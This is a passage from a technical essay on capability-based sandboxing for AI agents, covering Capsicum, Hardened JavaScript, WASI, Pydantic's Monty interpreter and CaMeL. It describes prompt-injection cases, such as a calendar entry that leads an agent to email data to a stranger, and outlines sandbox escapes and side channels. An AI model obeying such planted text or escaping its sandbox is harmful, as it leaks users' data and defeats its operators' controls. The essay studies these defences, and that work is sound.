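Capabilities can be revoked, although critics have also complained that they can't. The usual method is to give out access to an intermediary instead of the resource itself. For example, a developer could give the agent a forwarder that passes its requests to a package registry, and keep a switch that turns the forwarder off. Turning it off also cuts off any program the agent has shared its access with.

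In a mailing-list message with the same title as *Capability Myths Demolished*, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the model. The complaint is fair when it comes to revocation, because the developer has to set up the forwarder before granting access. If the agent already has direct access to the registry, adding a forwarder later won't revoke that access. No form of revocation can recover information that a program has already read.

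### Capsicum

In 2010, *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues) added capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix operating system. A program opens what it needs and then enters capability mode, which neither it nor its child processes can leave. From then on, the kernel refuses requests that depend on global names, such as file paths, process numbers and network addresses. The program can still use what it has open, and each open file can be limited to a subset of about 60 rights. If the program has a folder open, it can also open files beneath that folder.

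Watson and colleagues put the ban on paths in the one kernel function that looks up every path, so they didn't have to identify each system call that might use one. That mattered for a call that runs a program from an already open file. The call takes no path, but the program file contains the path of a helper program, which the kernel then opens. They still needed lists elsewhere. For example, they reviewed about 3,000 system settings and permitted roughly 30.

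The researchers adapted several existing programs, including tcpdump, which prints network traffic and had a history of security flaws in the code that interprets it. Because tcpdump opens its data source early and then processes packets in a loop, they could put the risky part into capability mode by adding two lines. The restricted code could still read the user's key presses through the terminal, so they removed that right with a few more lines. Looking up host names also stopped working, because a library didn't open its settings file until after the restriction began, so they moved the lookups to a separate local service.

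Moving compression into a separate sandbox added 409 lines to the compression program gzip, an increase of about 16%. The new version was faster at first because the researchers had forgotten to pass the compression level to the sandbox.

Sandboxing the Chromium browser with Capsicum took about 100 added lines of code. Chromium's Windows sandbox had 22,350 lines, and its seccomp sandbox for Linux had 11,301. The Capsicum version would have taken far more than 100 lines if Chromium's developers had not already divided the browser into processes with different privileges.

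FreeBSD has included Capsicum since version 9 and enabled it by default since version 10. Mainline Linux doesn't include it, which limits its use for coding agents. In October 2023, FreeBSD's developers fixed a flaw in a newer system call that copies data between open files. The call checked for the rights to read and write but not for the separate right to choose a position in the file. A program could therefore access parts of an open file that its capability should have blocked, but the flaw didn't let it open other files.

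### Hardened JavaScript and the WebAssembly System Interface

Hardened JavaScript does something similar within a single process. A library freezes JavaScript's standard objects so that one piece of code can't alter them for another. It then runs untrusted code in compartments, which contain those standard objects and whatever the application passes in. A plugin that receives only a function for looking up a customer's name can call that function but can't reach the file system. The application and the plugin can safely share the frozen objects, whereas vm2 has to wrap every object that crosses its boundary.

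MetaMask, a widely used cryptocurrency wallet, relies on the Hardened JavaScript library to isolate code from other developers. The library and the JavaScript engine together enforce this isolation. The library can't remove the language feature that loads modules, so it searches untrusted code for that feature and rejects any code that contains it. In August 2023 the maintainers disclosed that the search had missed one way of writing the feature, which could let a plugin run any code on the host. They corrected the search. The capability design was sound, but it depended on a small text check that failed the way denylists do.

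The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of functions through which WebAssembly programs use files, clocks and networks. The host gives a program handles for particular folders, and the WebAssembly engine lets the program open files only relative to those handles. n8n's old Python node also ran in WebAssembly, but its host let the code access all of Node.js.

Incomplete lists have caused failures in WASI too. Windows treats certain file names as devices, such as serial ports, in every folder. Wasmtime, a popular WebAssembly engine, blocked a list of these names, but in November 2024 its developers reported that the list had missed a few variants. A program with access to even one folder could have used them to reach a device. The developers added the missing names.

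Several engines support WASI, but developers have to compile their programs for it. It also has no standard way for one program to start another, which a typical test suite needs to do constantly.

### Monty

Pydantic, which makes tools for Python developers, has built Monty, a Python interpreter for code written by AI models. Pydantic argues that sandbox developers usually work backwards, taking a complete computer and trying to block the dangerous parts. With Monty, it prefers to "start from nothing, then selectively grant capabilities".

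According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, Monty has no operation that opens a file or a network connection by itself. The application supplies any outside functions. When the code calls one, Monty pauses while the application runs the function with its own authority, then continues with the result. In the summarising example, the application could supply one function that returns the log and another that saves the report. Monty can't load third-party Python packages.

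The first version of Monty left out much of Python, including classes. Willison thought this mattered less than one might expect, because a model can read the error message and try another approach (*Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*). He also ran Monty inside WebAssembly, which added a second sandbox.

In May 2026 Pydantic offered a bounty to anyone who could steal a secret from Monty, and someone did within 48 hours. Monty periodically frees the memory of objects that the program can no longer use. To find them, it starts from a set of objects known to be in use, but that set omitted a list that Monty was still sorting. This mistake allowed a full escape because a section of Monty's code bypassed the usual safety checks of Rust, the language Monty is written in. Pydantic added the missing objects in version 0.0.16 and paid $5,000. The escape exploited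 a bug in the interpreter rather than a carelessly granted permission, just as the Cowork escape exploited a bug in the Linux kernel.

Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that nobody escaped in the second round, which ran from the end of May until August. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, since nobody knows how much skilled effort went into the attempts. Pydantic conceded that even the first round's 1.5 million requests hadn't covered every possible attack.

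The company also reduced the damage an escape could do. Monty originally ran inside the application's process. Prefect, which uses Monty by default in one of its products, pointed out that an escape would then compromise the host. Monty for Python now runs either on another machine or in separate worker processes that start without the application's environment variables. Pydantic (2026) released version 1.7.0 on 24 November and classifies it as stable enough for production.

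Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes* reports an October 2026 benchmark of 5,276 runs with eight models. On long tasks, seven of the models had success rates 3 to 44 percentage points higher when they wrote code for Monty than when they called the same tools one at a time. The eighth solved every task either way. A small part of Python is evidently enough for jobs that consist of calling known tools, but the benchmark didn't compare Monty with a full computer.

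### When the granted function is too powerful

Monty can limit a program to the functions it is given, but it can't make those functions safe. Pydantic warns that a function that reads any path gives the program access to the file system, and one that fetches any web address gives it access to the network. The modules permitted in vm2 and the approved domain in Cowork caused the same problem.

Pydantic's earlier tool for running Python, for example, had two vulnerabilities. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) describes how the tool let Python code reach the surrounding JavaScript environment, the same gap that researchers found in n8n. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25904* (2026) describes a network permission that also covered services on the host machine, which often trust local requests. Pydantic has archived the tool.

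Narrower functions reduce this problem, as they would for vm2's modules. The application can supply a function that takes no path and returns today's log, instead of one that reads files. However, somebody has to write and review each of these functions.

Even a program limited to narrow functions can be tricked into using one for the wrong person, which is called a confused deputy attack. Rajani, Garg and Rezk define these attacks formally and show that capabilities alone don't prevent all of them (*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*). For example, an agent that is allowed to read a calendar and send email may need both functions for its work, but text hidden in a calendar entry could cause it to send the calendar to a stranger.

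### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, is meant to stop attacks that use instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a colleague's address in some meeting notes and send the colleague a report. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A restricted Python interpreter runs the program, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts the address from the notes. Hidden text in the notes can't add a step, because the model that wrote the program never saw the notes.

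The text could still make the second model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may see it. Before sending the report, the interpreter checks a policy, which might block sending a private file to an address taken from an untrusted document, or require asking the user first. The CaMeL paper calls these tags capabilities, but unlike the capabilities in Capsicum or Monty, they describe data and don't give the program access to a resource.

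"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" tests CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat while attackers try to plant instructions. In the first version of the paper, CaMeL solved 67% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place. In the revised version it solved 77%, against 84% for an agent without the defence. That loss of seven percentage points seems modest in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model detecting an attack.

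The guarantee doesn't stop a document from making a summary false, and somebody still has to write sensible policies. If the policies require the user's approval too often, approval fatigue returns. Foerster and others adapted the approach in 2026 for agents that operate a desktop computer, where the plan has to cover possible screens in advance. Their version retained at most 57% of the performance of the leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

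Fixing a failing test would probably be harder still, because the agent chooses which file to open after reading an error message, then revises its plan after reading the code. Either the message or the code could contain an injection, but a plan written without reading them would rarely fix the bug.

### What a coding agent would need

Most development tools rely on ambient authority. A compiler looks for libraries in standard folders, and a test runner starts other programs by name. Capsicum's developers suggest a gradual approach, in which each program gives up its general access once it has opened what it needs. This worked for tcpdump but required changing the program and testing it carefully, and a typical project depends on hundreds of packages that nobody has adapted. A launcher can give up this access on behalf of simple programs that only read one stream of data and write another.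 For everything else, a container can provide the folders and programs that the tools need, without access to the rest of the machine.

A program may also learn a secret through a side channel, such as how long an operation takes, even if it has no capability for the secret itself. For this reason, Monty's developers treat the clock as a weak capability and let the application freeze it. But Monty supplies a working clock by default, and a coding agent needs one to run performance tests. Capabilities can limit what a program measures, but they can't guarantee that two programs sharing a processor learn nothing about each other.

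The more serious difficulty is the number of grants. If a program can read r resources and send data through w channels, there are

r × w

direct routes by which information might leak. The summarising script has one readable file and one writable report, so the developer has a single route to consider. An agent with 200 readable folders and 30 permitted hosts has 6,000. Each grant may be reasonable on its own, but nobody will check every combination, and the agent's reach begins to resemble that of an ordinary account. Pydantic itself advises using a container or virtual machine for coding agents that install packages or run build tools.

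Developers can follow that advice and still use capabilities for parts of the job. The agent could work in a container while a script that processes customer data gets access to only one input file and one output file. The proxy that keeps the GitHub token out of Claude Code's cloud sessions already works similarly. In the failing-test example, if a test really needed the database, the developer could supply a function that runs one read-only query instead of sharing the password file.
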